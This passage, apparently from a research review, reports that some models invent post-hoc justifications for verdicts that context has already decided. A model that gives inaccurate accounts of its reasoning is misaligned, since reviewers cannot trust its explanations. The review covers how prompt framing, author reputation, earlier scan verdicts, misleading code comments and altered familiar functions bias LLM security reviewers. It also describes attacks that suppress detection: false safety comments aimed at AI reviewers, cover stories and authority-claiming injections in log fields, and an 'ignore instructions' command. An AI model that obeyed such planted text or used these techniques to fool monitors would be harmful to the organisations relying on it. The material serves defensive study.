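| Mistral Small 3 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 | 26.0 | −9.4 | 21.6 |
| GPT 5.2 | −4.4 | 1.1* | 21.5 | 11.5 | −9.3 | −0.5* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7* | −0.4* | 13.6 | 16.9 | 28.1 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8 | 0.0* | 19.9 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 7.8 |

To compare the biases, Shahriar and colleagues divided the size of each gap by the model's recall under the neutral prompt and averaged the results over all models, languages and versions. This relative susceptibility was 33.2% for framing, 23.5% for anchoring and 18.4% for the halo effect.

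Dividing each gap by the model's neutral recall makes models with low neutral recall look more affected. DeepSeek's gap of 16.9 points for the security persona is 52% of its neutral recall, while Mistral's larger gap of 23.5 points is 29% of its own. Without the division, the average effects on the C and C++ code are 22.4 percentage points for framing, 15.7 for anchoring and 14.0 for the halo effect, so their order is the same either way.

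### Author reputation

Open and commercial models differ more on the halo effect than on the other two biases. The five open models averaged gaps of 18.5 points for the security persona and 24.2 for the contributor persona. No commercial model had a gap larger than 4.4 points in either direction on the C and C++ code.

With the security persona, most of the change in recall came from the reassuring author. In DeepSeek, Mistral and both Llama models, naming the principal engineer lowered recall by 7 to 17 points from the neutral level, while naming the junior developer raised it by at most 7 points. With the contributor persona, the alarming author usually had the larger effect. When the author was the rejected newcomer, Llama 3.3 flagged 85.3% of the vulnerable functions, up from 52.2% under the neutral prompt, but it also flagged 79.9% of the harmless functions, up from 49.4%.

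Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of only −0.7 points for the security persona, but 27 of its verdicts changed with the author. It labeled 12 vulnerable functions "safe" when the engineer was the author and "vulnerable" when the junior developer was. Another 15 changed the other way. The gap is small because these changes mostly cancel out, leaving a net difference of three functions out of 435.

Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposing halo effects in one model. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain it, since tossing a coin 27 times often gives a split as even as 12 to 15. Repeating the test with the same prompt would help distinguish the two explanations.

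Naming either author made Claude more likely to flag code. Its recall was 73.1% when the prompt named no author, 83.2% with the engineer and 82.5% with the junior developer, while its false positive rate rose from 63.5% to about 80% and 78%, respectively. This change is harder to attribute to chance than the recall gap, which doesn't show it because the gap compares only the two authors with each other. On the Java code, recall did differ between the two authors, but in the unexpected direction, at 61.0% with the junior developer and 70.8% with the engineer.

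GPT 5.2 also flagged more code from the engineer. Its verdict differed between the two security personas on 28 vulnerable functions, and for 23 of them it flagged the code only when it was attributed to the engineer. Mentioning security expertise may lead some models to review code more strictly and act as a recommendation in others, but nobody has tested that explanation.

### Task wording

Framing was the only bias for which every recall gap was positive, in all eight models and all three languages.

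Mentioning consequences in the prompt affected recall almost only when the consequence was the benefit of recognising safe code. That wording lowered recall by an average of 25.4 points compared with the neutral prompt, and Llama 3.3's recall fell from 52.2% to 10.6%. Mentioning the danger of a breach changed average recall by only 0.2 points. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that models already associate vulnerability detection with breaches, so a reminder adds little, whereas keeping a development pipeline moving is a new reason to pass code.

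The goal wording affected recall mostly when it suggested a problem. A request to verify compliance lowered recall by 3.5 points on average, while a request to identify violations raised it by 16.1 points. Qwen's recall nearly doubled, from 39.3% to 75.5%, but its false positive rate rose by about as much, from 38.2% to 74.8%.

Strictly defined, a framing effect requires logically equivalent presentations, and neither comparison meets that definition. Looking for compliance and looking for violations are different tasks, as Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge. They treat the consequence statements as equivalent, but one is about the harm from false alarms and the other about the harm from missed vulnerabilities. A person who hears only about delays has some reason to flag less. Still, a team that mentions delays in its review prompt probably does not intend to lose more than a third of its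 detections (25.4 points from an average neutral recall of about 69%). The maintainers or the tool's vendor normally write that prompt, so they could cause this loss without any attacker.

### Earlier scan results

Six of the eight models flagged more of the vulnerable code after an alarming scan result than after a reassuring one, with every version of the anchor. The effect was largest for Llama 3.3, whose recall was 28.3% when an earlier analysis had marked the code safe and 69.2% when it had marked the code vulnerable.

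Averaged across five of these six models (all but Llama 3.3), a "safe" verdict in the prompt shifted recall by 11.1 points from its neutral level, while a passed check shifted it by 4.1. A pipeline that reports only that a check passed would therefore lose less recall than one that reports a "safe" verdict, at least with models like these. A "vulnerable" verdict and a failed check each shifted recall by 8.0 points on average.

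GPT 5.2 and Mistral Small 3 responded to the explicit verdict in the wrong direction, flagging fewer vulnerable functions after a "vulnerable" verdict than after a "safe" one. GPT flagged about 81% of the vulnerable functions when told that an earlier analysis had marked the code vulnerable, down from 90% under the neutral prompt. The "safe" verdict and the check results barely changed its recall. Mistral's recall, however, was much higher after a failed check than after a passed one. The reversed response to the verdict occurred in all three languages, so it is unlikely to come from an oddity in one dataset. Shahriar and colleagues do not explain its cause.

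An operator therefore cannot assume that passing on a correct warning will help. With the warning, GPT 5.2 would have missed about one in ten of the cases it detected without it.

### How firm the gaps are

For each gap, Shahriar and colleagues ran McNemar's exact test, which uses only the items whose verdict differs between the two contexts. It tests whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other by more than chance would explain. Of the 144 gaps, 133 were significant at the 5% level, compared with about seven expected if context had no effect.

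They also repeated the experiments three times on a subset of 180 vulnerable and 180 harmless functions, leaving out Gemini because it was slow. In 37 of 42 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the recall gap excluded zero. The five exceptions were both of GPT's halo gaps, both of Claude's, and GPT's gap for the check result. GPT's wrong-way response to the security persona is therefore less certain than its significant result on the full C and C++ set suggests, although GPT responded in the same direction in Java and Python.

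The main runs used a temperature of 0.2. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. Lowering it to zero reduced the average size of the gaps only from 19.7 to 18.5 points.

The experimental format may matter more than chance. The models saw single functions and could not check how the rest of the program used them. The prompts were zero-shot (they contained no worked examples). The models had to reply with only a short structured record, giving the verdict first and then an explanation of at most ten words, so a model without a hidden reasoning stage had no room to work through the code before choosing a verdict. Review agents that can open other files and write out an analysis might react less to the same context, but this experiment cannot show whether they do.

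### Why alarming context does not improve detection

If reassurance causes models to miss vulnerabilities, making every prompt alarming would yield some more detections, but with a matching rise in false positives.

Shahriar and colleagues plotted the false positive gap against the recall gap for all 48 combinations of model, bias and version on the C and C++ code. A straight line fitted to these points has a slope of 0.994 (95% confidence interval 0.916 to 1.073), so a recall gap ten points larger comes with a false positive gap about ten points larger. The points lie close to the line (r = 0.965). The team compares context to a volume knob for how readily a model flags code.

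This result partly reflects how poorly the models separated vulnerable functions from harmless ones under the neutral prompt. Llama 4 flagged 91.3% of the vulnerable functions and 90.8% of the harmless ones, and Mistral flagged slightly more of the harmless ones. Claude and Gemini separated them best, but their rates were only about 10 and 12 points apart. When a model cannot separate two groups, anything that makes it flag more will raise both rates by about the same amount. The slope is therefore good evidence that context did not give these models an ability they lacked, but it is weaker evidence of how context would affect a detector that is already good.

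Shahriar and colleagues measure whether a context helps by subtracting the rise in false positives from the rise in recall, both compared with the neutral prompt. The result was positive in only 14 of the 48 combinations, all with open models, and in none of the 18 with commercial models. The highest was 3.6 points, for Qwen with a "vulnerable" verdict from an earlier analysis.

Asking DeepSeek to identify violations raised its recall from 32.6% to 64.9% and its false positive rate from 27.9% to 64.3%. In a hypothetical stream of 1,000 changes, 10 of them vulnerable, it would find about 3 more vulnerabilities and raise about 360 more false alarms. Flagging 64% of the changes at random would give almost the same result. Such alarming wording could still suit a team that can check every flag accurately with little effort, but the team would then rely mainly on that check to separate vulnerabilities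 from false alarms.

### Which flaws context affects most

Context changed verdicts more for some kinds of flaw than for others. Two members of the team sorted the 14 most common weakness classes in PrimeVul into a reasoning group and a pattern group. To find a flaw in the reasoning group, the reviewer has to follow the program's state, such as the values it holds or the order of its operations. Flaws in the pattern group have a recognisable surface form, such as copying data without a length check. The table gives the average size of the recall gap for each group, in percentage points.

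| Context | Reasoning group | Pattern group |
|---|---|---|
| Author (halo) | 17.0 | 8.6 |
| Earlier scan result (anchoring) | 16.8 | 10.5 |
| Goal wording | 23.2 | 18.0 |
| Consequence wording | 25.7 | 24.8 |

Division by zero had the largest halo gap, at 24.3 points, and double free, in which a program releases the same memory twice, had the smallest, at 5.0. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that a familiar pattern gives strong evidence of a flaw, whereas code with a reasoning-dependent flaw looks mostly correct and leaves the model close to its decision threshold. This fits Thornton's finding that misleading comments had little effect on flaws the models detected easily. The consequence wording is the exception because its reassuring version lowered recall for both kinds of flaw, by about 30 points for reasoning flaws and 27 for pattern flaws.

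The grouping is open to question because it puts double free in the pattern group and use after free (using memory the program has already released) in the reasoning group, although both can require following the same memory through a function. The two members agreed on 13 of the 14 classes, which shows that they applied the distinction consistently, but not that models process the two groups differently. Comparing flaws by how confidently each model detects them without context would test the explanation more directly.

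### When context is real information

Some data supports the objection that an author's record or an earlier scan is legitimate information, at least for authors. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) covers 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects, 413 of which contained vulnerable changes. Changes by less experienced contributors were 1.8 to 24 times as likely to be vulnerable. Experienced contributors still wrote most of the vulnerable changes, so a reviewer who checked their code less carefully would miss many of these changes.

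Perl, Dechand and colleagues (2015) built the same idea into a tool, *VCCFinder*. They trained a classifier on code measurements and repository data, including the contributor's experience, and compared it with Flawfinder, a scanner that analyzes only code. At the same recall, their classifier produced 36 false positives and Flawfinder produced 5,460. The comparison does not show how much of that reduction came from including the contributor's experience. A later attempt to replicate the results failed.

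Research on ordinary bugs is less consistent. *Influence of Technical and Social Factors for Introducing Bugs* (2018) reports that, in most of the projects it covers, the share of buggy changes fell as developers gained experience. *On Relating Technical, Social Factors, and the Introduction of Bugs* (2018) describes earlier findings as contradictory, with some linking experience to more bugs. A reviewer could reasonably take an author's record into account, but nobody can give a single correct weight for it.

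Shahriar and colleagues accept that context can be informative but give two reasons why this does not justify the models' behavior. First, a sensible reviewer who learns that the author is a novice would inspect the code more closely, which should not increase false positives because closer inspection of harmless code should find nothing. Yet the models' false positives rose almost as much as their recall. Second, an author's good reputation does not remove a vulnerability, but the models missed flaws under reassuring contexts that they had caught when those contexts were absent.

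Both replies assume that inspection can settle the question. A reviewer with imperfect evidence has to combine it with background information, and the rational way to do so is Bayes' rule:

odds after review = odds before review × weight of the context × weight of the code evidence

Each weight is how many times more likely that information is to appear with vulnerable code than with safe code. If context multiplies the odds that code is vulnerable by λ, a rational reviewer whose ability to tell vulnerable code from safe code is d′ moves the flagging threshold by ln(λ)/d′ standard deviations, under the same normal-curve assumptions as before.

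A hypothetical reviewer has a d′ of 1, better than any of these models achieved on the C and C++ pairs. In this example, inexperienced authors' odds of submitting vulnerable code are 1.8 times those of experienced authors, which is the low end of the range from the 2014 data. The reviewer treats an unnamed author as halfway between the two groups.

| Author | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
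| Not named | 69% | 31% |
| Experienced | 58% | 21% |
| Inexperienced | 79% | 42% |

Both gaps are about 20 points. A perfectly rational reviewer would therefore show the same matched movement as the models, and would also miss vulnerabilities with the reassuring context that it caught without it. A ratio of 24 would give gaps of about 84 points. A less able reviewer should rely on the author even more. With a d′ of 0.5, a ratio of 1.8 produces gaps of about 43 points. Neither the matching error rates nor the size of the gaps can therefore distinguish bias from sensible updating.

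The contributor persona contrasts a veteran with a first-time contributor, a difference that the 2014 data link to vulnerabilities. It therefore does not settle whether any statement about an author can influence the open models. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that any statement can, but they regard the persona as unrelated to security because it concerns efficiency.

Consistency between contexts is a better test. A reviewer that would flag a function whether a veteran or a newcomer wrote it should also flag it when the author is unknown. Qwen flagged 63.7% of the vulnerable functions when the author was a veteran and 74.9% when the author was a newcomer, but only 39.3% when no author was given. Shahriar and colleagues found that models with the expected halo effect almost never caught a vulnerability with the reassuring author that they missed with the alarming one. So Qwen must have flagged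 roughly a quarter of the functions under both authors but passed them when no author was given. Whatever a reviewer believes about veterans and newcomers, those verdicts are consistent only if the mere mention of an author is evidence of a flaw.

GPT flagged less code after an earlier analysis gave a "vulnerable" verdict, which is similarly hard to defend. That response makes sense only if the earlier analysis is wrong more often than chance, and nothing in the prompt suggested that.

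The models' explanations give a little more evidence of bias. GPT judged nine vulnerable functions safe under the neutral prompt and when they were attributed to a junior developer, but vulnerable when they were attributed to a security engineer. It identified the real flaw in two, was partly right in two and was wrong in five. In one, a duplicate name could crash the program, but GPT reported a problem with a pointer that did not exist. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that models invent a justification after context has determined the verdict. Their answer format requires the verdict before the explanation, which contributes to this.

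Even when authors differ in risk, an author's record is a poor basis for judging whether a particular change is vulnerable. Only about one in 650 review requests in the 2014 data contained a vulnerable change, so more than 95% of the changes from an author with 24 times the average risk would still contain no vulnerability. An author's record is more useful for deciding which changes to read carefully first. In the experiment, half of the C and C++ functions were vulnerable and every function appeared with every author, so the author's name did not help predict whether a function was vulnerable, although the models could not detect this.

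### Claims a model can check against the code

A bare scan verdict gives a model nothing to verify. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested more specific claims, such as a note that an earlier line checks whether a number is within its permitted range. They wrote a program that lists the risky operations in a C or C++ function and the checks that protect them. They gave models either the program's true notes or false notes about the same operations. The false notes claimed either that a missing check existed (a false assurance) or that an existing check was missing (a false alarm). Reading the function was enough to disprove both kinds.

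The study covers 916 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions from PrimeVul and 16,572 reviews by eleven model configurations. Its prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, whereas the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues used a short-answer format.

True notes raised accuracy by only two percentage points in the two configurations that reviewed the functions with and without the full set of notes, a difference that could easily be chance. Compared with true notes, false assurances significantly lowered the detection of vulnerable functions in five of the eleven configurations, by 11 to 19 points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy on fixed functions. With deepseek-chat, DeepSeek's non-reasoning model, false alarms raised that accuracy from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

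The models' answers support that explanation. deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers and false assurances in only 28%. When Liu and Gao asked it directly to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. So it could usually recognise false assurances, but often did not check them during a normal review. It was also too sceptical of warnings, refuting 45% of the true ones.

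Liu and Gao compared the effects of false assurances and false alarms across models. They measured how far each kind of note moved verdicts towards its own claim, then subtracted the shift for alarms from the shift for assurances. A general change in readiness to flag would make the difference about zero. Before testing seven new models, they recorded their prediction that the difference would be positive. The difference averaged 16 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 24, and was positive in six of the seven models.

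The volume-knob account therefore applies only to context that a model cannot check. A "vulnerable" label with no details can raise false positives, whereas a warning about a particular line can lead the model to evidence that the warning is wrong. An assurance that a particular line is safe gives the model a reason to stop examining it.

The design probably exaggerates the harm from false assurances. On vulnerable functions, the false notes replaced the true notes' warning about the flaw with an assurance, so the fall in detection reflects both the missing warning and the false assurance. The asymmetry also varied between models. Alibaba's qwen-plus disputed assurances slightly more often than alarms and lost almost no detections on the first set of functions, but it lost 11 points on another set.

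Earlier scan results can be useful when something other than the model's general impression tests them. *VulnSAGE* (2026) describes a system in which a language model interprets a scanner's report and cites the code relationships its interpretation relies on. Ordinary program analysis then checks those relationships. On 187 reports, the system rejected 89 of 97 false alarms and kept 85 of 90 real defects. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes a system in which program analysis also makes the final decision. On 200 warnings about Android device drivers, this system removed between 78 and 102 of the 160 false alarms, depending on the language model, and missed none of the 40 confirmed bugs. When the language model made the decision instead, every model tested missed some of those bugs.

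## Familiar-looking code and superficial cues inside the code

In the experiments described so far, verdicts changed while the code stayed the same. Models can also make the opposite mistake and give the same answer about code that has changed. Take this short Python function:

```python
def sum_to(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n):
        total = total + i
    return total
```

The function looks like the usual way to add up the whole numbers from 1 to n, so a reader who recognises it will expect 15 for n = 5. In Python, though, `range(1, n)` stops at n - 1, so the loop adds 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the function returns 10. The usual version uses `range(1, n + 1)`.

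A model that answers 15 has reported what such code normally does. Bernstein, Beste and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know This Function*, call this abstraction bias. They suggest that models see common functions so often in training that they recall the purpose of a familiar one and skip its details. Let P be the usual function and P′ the altered one. If exec is the result of running the code and f is the result a model predicts, the bias appears when

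exec(P′) ≠ exec(P) but f(P′) ≈ f(P).

This falls outside the operational definition of bias because the evidence itself changes. It is still a systematic error, since the wrong answers tend towards the usual behaviour.

### How altered functions mislead models

Bernstein and colleagues tested whether the bias could make a model misread a whole program. They tried ten altered functions in each of 50 short Python programs. The added function left the program's output unchanged, but anyone who mistook it for the usual version would predict a different output. The models had to predict the output of these programs and, as a control, of programs containing the unaltered function. The team repeated each query ten times. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

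| Model | Original program | With the usual function | With the altered function |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 93.5 | 8.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.3 | 77.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.2 | 88.2 | 24.1 |

The usual function lowered scores only slightly, so the extra code alone cannot explain the drop. The team had selected the altered functions because they misled GPT-4o, so the selection itself partly caused that model's low score. The team did not use Claude or Gemini to select the functions, so those models' scores are better evidence that models from different developers share the bias.

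Most attempts to find such functions failed. In a search of 1,000 attempts, with one alteration per function, 81 worked in one setting and 88 in another. Altered checks for prime numbers or vowels misled models easily, while altered functions for approximating π often did not. The table therefore shows how much selected functions can mislead a model. It would greatly overstate how often a reviewer misses an ordinary bug.

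The effect persisted when the code was translated into other programming languages. The three models averaged about 79% in each language with the usual functions, but 24.6% in C, 19.3% in Rust and 21.8% in Go with the altered ones.

The effect also persisted when the team replaced every name in the functions with random letters. Accuracy on the altered functions rose only from 11.7% to 18.9%. (The paper labels these figures as attack success rates, but they fit the other results only as accuracy.) The models apparently recognised the code more by its structure than by its names.

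Warning the models about the bias did not change their average accuracy on the altered functions, which was 16.7% with and without the warning. The team explained the bias in the prompt, included an example and told the models to check the logic carefully. Gemini improved by about three points, and the other two models got slightly worse.

Reasoning models initially did much better, correctly reading most of the functions that had misled the older models. But at the 2026 NDSS security conference, Bernstein and colleagues reported that a new set of functions, produced with reasoning models, cut the accuracy of o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 with extended thinking from an average of 97.8% to 29.0%. The team also tested the coding agents Cursor and GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-5, on 50 popular open-source projects and misled them in up to 97% of attempts, though the average could be much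 lower.

Predicting a program's output is a different task from finding a vulnerability. A reviewer who misunderstands what a program does can miss a flaw that depends on that behavior, but might also flag the odd function for another reason. The main experiment did not measure how often either happens.

Bernstein and colleagues also propose using the bias defensively, to protect code from copying and websites from automated scraping. When they asked models to rewrite programs in another style, altered functions reduced the share of rewrites that still worked from 84.3% to 49.7%. On web pages, similar functions reduced the share of accurate summaries from 65.5% to 12.0%, while visitors saw the normal page. Other proposed uses include traps for automated attack tools and hidden marks that reveal unauthorised copying. These methods would presumably also mislead legitimate tools, including the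 owner's own code reviewer.

### Comments, names and unused code

Comments and variable names do not affect what a program does, but a model reads them along with the rest of the code. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) measured how such cues influence six models that judge whether a program is correct. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), they selected 200 beginner-level contest problems, each with one correct and one wrong solution written by people, and removed the existing comments. The models saw the problem and a solution, and reasoned step by step before giving a verdict.

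The team then added one of six cues, none of which changed the program's behaviour. Four were comments: a claim that the code was correct, a hint that an expert wrote it, a hint that a beginner wrote it, and a description of a different task. The other two were random variable names and an unused function.

The two strongest cues had opposite effects. In the Python results, each cell gives the percentage of correct programs the model accepted, then the percentage of wrong programs it accepted.

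| Model | No cue | Claim of correctness | Wrong task description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7 / 36.9 | 92.2 / 49.0 | 60.5 / 17.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 / 36.5 | 88.1 / 48.2 | 68.8 / 23.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2 / 19.3 | 82.8 / 34.7 | 48.7 / 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0 / 16.5 | 83.3 / 41.9 | 24.5 / 7.0 |

A claim of correctness made every model accept more programs, both correct and incorrect. In a test using only correct programs, the comment would therefore appear to have greatly improved Llama. Applying the signal detection formulas to acceptance instead of flagging gives d′ values of 0.95 to 1.36 without the claim and 1.17 to 1.44 with it. The claim mainly moved the models' decision threshold, as false assurances did in the vulnerability experiments.

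A comment describing the wrong task made the models reject more programs. GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs fell by 26.7 points. A mismatched comment gives a judge some reason to suspect that the programmer solved the wrong problem, but the judge could have checked this by reading the program. Larger models were more affected than smaller ones from the same developer. The average shift was 20.8 points for GPT-4o and 16.1 for GPT-4o-mini, and 19.1 for Llama 70B and 11.7 for Llama 8B.

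Comments about the author had less influence. A hint that the author was a beginner shifted accuracy by 5.6 points on average, nearly always because the models rejected more programs. A hint that the author was an expert had a weaker and less consistent effect.

Random variable names usually made the models more lenient, with an average shift of 4.3 points. In a follow-up on the Python programs, even two-letter random names made Gemini more lenient, and longer names strengthened the effect. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding eight raised Gemini's acceptance of wrong programs from 36.5% to 53.4%. Adding eight also made the programs more than five times as long, so length alone might explain the increase.

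Moon and colleagues also asked Gemini to write test cases before judging. This cut the average shift from 8.4 to 4.1 points on wrong programs, but only from 5.2 to 4.2 on correct ones. Average accuracy without any cue fell from 71.6% to about 67%.

### Misleading comments in security reviews

Comments had much less effect on the security reviewers in Thornton's experiment. For each model, the table counts the vulnerable programs whose result changed between the version without comments and the version with false assurances in the comments. Most of the programs are 15 to 60 lines long.

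| Model | Detected without comments | Detections lost with comments | Detections gained with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 12 | 17 |

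Across 773 pairs of reviews, the models lost 48 detections and gained 53, which is strong evidence against a large average loss. The results for individual models are less precise. Llama 3.3 changed its result on 23 programs, and McNemar's test could miss a true loss as large as about ten points.

The 28 induced misses that Thornton counts evidently come from the five commercial models, under three different review prompts. The three open models lost another 34 detections. Thornton ran each version only once per prompt, so chance could account for many of these. Chance is a less convincing explanation for one Java program, where three commercial models missed an authorisation flaw when they read the same misleading comment.

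Thornton's keyword scoring could also have hidden some harm, because a model might repeat a keyword from the comment while dismissing the problem. He argues that any scoring error cancels out because he applied the same keywords to both versions, but this error can occur only in the version with the comment. He checked 14 responses to the more elaborate comments and found one such repetition. That suggests the problem is small, although 14 responses are too few to be sure.

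For *Adversarial deception* (2026), Cloudflare, which runs customers' programs on its network, took 100 scripts it already knew to be malicious or abusive, added comments containing false safety notices for AI reviewers, and asked seven models to classify the scripts. Detection by one of the cheaper models fell from 90% to 67% with as few as 20 comments, while at least one flagship model hardly reacted to small numbers of them. Very large numbers of comments made some models more suspicious.

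Cloudflare attributes much of the variation to how much of the file the comments take up. Average detection was 67% without comments, 53% when comments made up less than 1% of the file, and 99% when they made up more than a quarter. File size could explain both the drop and the rise. The same number of comments takes up a smaller share of a larger file, and the models detected only 12–18% of scripts over 3 MB, regardless of comments, but nearly all of those under 500 KB.

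Both tests used comments written in advance. According to *ALIBI* (2026), attackers who tailored their comments to the code consistently suppressed correct vulnerability reports from several kinds of detector.

### Why the results differ

Newer models may be harder to mislead, but that is unlikely to explain all of the difference between Moon and colleagues' results and Thornton's. The models that Moon and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025. Most of Thornton's commercial models are newer, but his three open models also date from 2024. A claim of correctness shifted the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by 24.7 points on average, whereas its close successor, Llama 3.3 70B, had a net loss of only one detection with Thornton's comments.

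The ease of Thornton's programs doesn't fully explain his result either. The commercial models he tested found nearly every flaw, but the open models missed between 28% and 47% of them even without comments. Many of the programs were probably near the limit of what the open models could detect, yet adding comments still didn't lower those models' average detection rate.

The difference in task is a more promising explanation. To accept a contest solution, a judge has to decide whether it works for every permitted input, and a claim of correctness directly answers that question. A security reviewer looks for particular flaws, many of which have a recognisable form. Thornton cites the study *CodeCrash*, by Lam and colleagues, in which misleading text inside code reduced performance on general code reasoning by an average of 23.2%. The answer format may matter too. Moon's judges gave a single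 verdict, while Thornton's reviewers listed vulnerabilities, so the reviewers could acknowledge a reassuring comment and still report the flaw.

A visible contradiction between the code and the comment may also help the model. If a comment says that a program handles a database query safely and the next line plainly does not, the model can compare the two. A bare claim that the code is correct doesn't contradict any particular line, and the functions that Bernstein and colleagues altered need not contain any false statement. In both cases, the model has to work through the code to discover that anything is wrong.

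However, Liu and Gao found that false assurances can still mislead a model when the code contradicts them. Their functions came from real projects, where the missing check is often harder to spot than in Thornton's short examples. Testing models on the same programs with the same comments, and asking both whether the code is correct and whether it is secure, would separate the effect of the task from these other differences.

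### Why deleting the description is not enough

A review tool can delete a pull request's title, description and commit messages without changing the diff. This removes the claims they contain but leaves every cue discussed in this section. The tool could also delete code comments, at the risk of losing useful explanations.

Names are harder to neutralise. Cloudflare recommends replacing variable names with neutral ones before a model reads the code. But in the experiment by Moon and colleagues, random names made the judges more lenient, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate for incorrect C++ programs rose by 12.6 percentage points. An operator who renames variables should check whether the new names shift verdicts too. Renaming also leaves a familiar function's structure unchanged, and in the tests by Bernstein and colleagues that structure was enough to mislead models most of the time.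 No tool can remove the structure, because it is part of what the model has to judge.

Running the code shows what a function returns for the inputs tried. Running everything would be slow and expensive, and is sometimes impossible, so Bernstein and colleagues recommend it for critical tasks, such as vulnerability detection and malware triage, and for code from untrusted sources. The operator should probably make the run compulsory, because the coding agents in their test could run code but were too confident in the familiar function to check it.

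## Alert triage, phishing detection and malware analysis

In alert triage, phishing detection and malware analysis, suspected attackers write much of the text that the model reads, just as contributors write the text of a pull request. The evidence on bias is much more limited than for code review. The closest studies of alert triage use synthetic logs or a simulated company, the main malware experiment used 35 files, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test of phishing detection.

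### An alert's path to the analyst

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for intrusions. Suppose a web server logs a request that looks like an attack on its database. A detection rule matches the request and raises an alert with a name and a severity label. Other tools then enrich the alert by adding facts about the addresses, devices and people involved. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a university SOC where a language model enriches the alerts. The model looks up the outside address in reputation services, finds the internal device that contacted it and identifies the device's owner. It then drafts a report with a verdict, and an analyst decides how to close the ticket.

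Some systems split the work between models. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) uses one model to summarise the findings and another to reach a verdict from that summary. The second model can request more investigation, but it may not detect that the summary left something out.

| Stage | Possible anchor or frame | Can an intruder influence it? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw event | A claim or explanation inside a text field | Yes, in fields that the sender fills in |
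| Rule name and severity | A label such as "low" or "critical" | Indirectly, because behaviour determines which rule fires |
| Enrichment | A clean address reputation, or the standing of the device's owner | Partly, for example by working from a respected cloud provider |
| Earlier tickets | Similar alerts that analysts closed as harmless | Partly, if the intruder caused some of them |
| Model summary | What it puts first, softens or omits | Through the material it summarises |
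| Analyst's question | A hypothesis, such as "this looks harmless" | Not normally |

The sender of a web request chooses the URL, the browser name and any username submitted. In cloud storage, according to *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), the client also supplies object names and request parameters. A model that reads an accurate log therefore reads text written by the intruder. A logged username is evidence that somebody tried it, but not evidence for any claim it contains.

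Withholding context would cause other errors. At the university, the model labelled 15 alerts about one tunnelling service as uncertain, and the analysts closed them as benign because they knew that students on the network commonly use such services. Earlier tickets could have supplied this information, but they might also have led the model to dismiss alerts about a real intruder using the same service. On another ticket, the alert linked to a known malware sample as background reading, and the model wrongly treated this context as evidence and reported the sample as found on the computer.

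### Triage tests that keep the event constant

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives a triage model the same alert with different severity labels, different earlier verdicts or a different order of evidence. The nearest evidence on earlier verdicts is *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), which reports that earlier scores sway models that grade answers. Its design includes randomly assigned scores, which carry no information about the answer's quality. A severity label could have a similar effect, though it is normally more informative than a random score.

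Researchers have varied the text in fields that an intruder can write to. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large technology company with 35 kinds of log, 26 types of attack and harmless activity that resembled the attacks. The triage model received an alert, up to 25 underlying events and facts about the people and devices involved. It was instructed to treat every field as untrusted. If it answered "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7, the system closed the alert.

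The model removed 90% of the false alarms it saw, but it also removed 31–44% of the attacks, leaving analysts with no alert about them. Those figures measure general accuracy. To test the effect of context, Canale added cover stories to the fields an attacker controls, which made the model remove more attacks. This is close to a paired test because the simulator could add the text while reproducing all the other events exactly.

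Canale also limited what the model could decide. When it could close only alerts with a lower risk score, and only at a confidence of 0.9 or more, the system recovered a third of the erased attacks, but attackers who adapted their stories still succeeded. In a fuller system, fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. The model erased none of the 25 attacks left to it, and none of the seven that an adaptive attacker targeted. With only seven attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about one in three. In three fresh simulations, the model erased four attacks.

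In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how particular kinds of added text affected GPT-4o-mini. They gave the model 200 synthetic log entries per condition, 120 of them malicious, and added text to one field of each malicious entry. The table shows the results without any defence.

| Added text | Malicious entries labelled benign | Summaries that accepted the text or hid the attack |
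|---|---|---|
| A plain command to ignore instructions | 0% | 7% |
| A false claim of authority with an instruction | 68% | 49% |
| An imitation of the system's own output, with a benign verdict | 17% | 96% |

Most of this is prompt injection. The difference between a plain command and a command with a claim of authority suggests that the apparent author mattered, much as in the halo effect. Pandey and Bhujang did not test a claim of authority without a command, so the experiment doesn't establish how well the claim would work alone. The 0% in the first row suggests that the model rarely missed these attacks unaided, although an obvious command may also have made it more likely to detect them.

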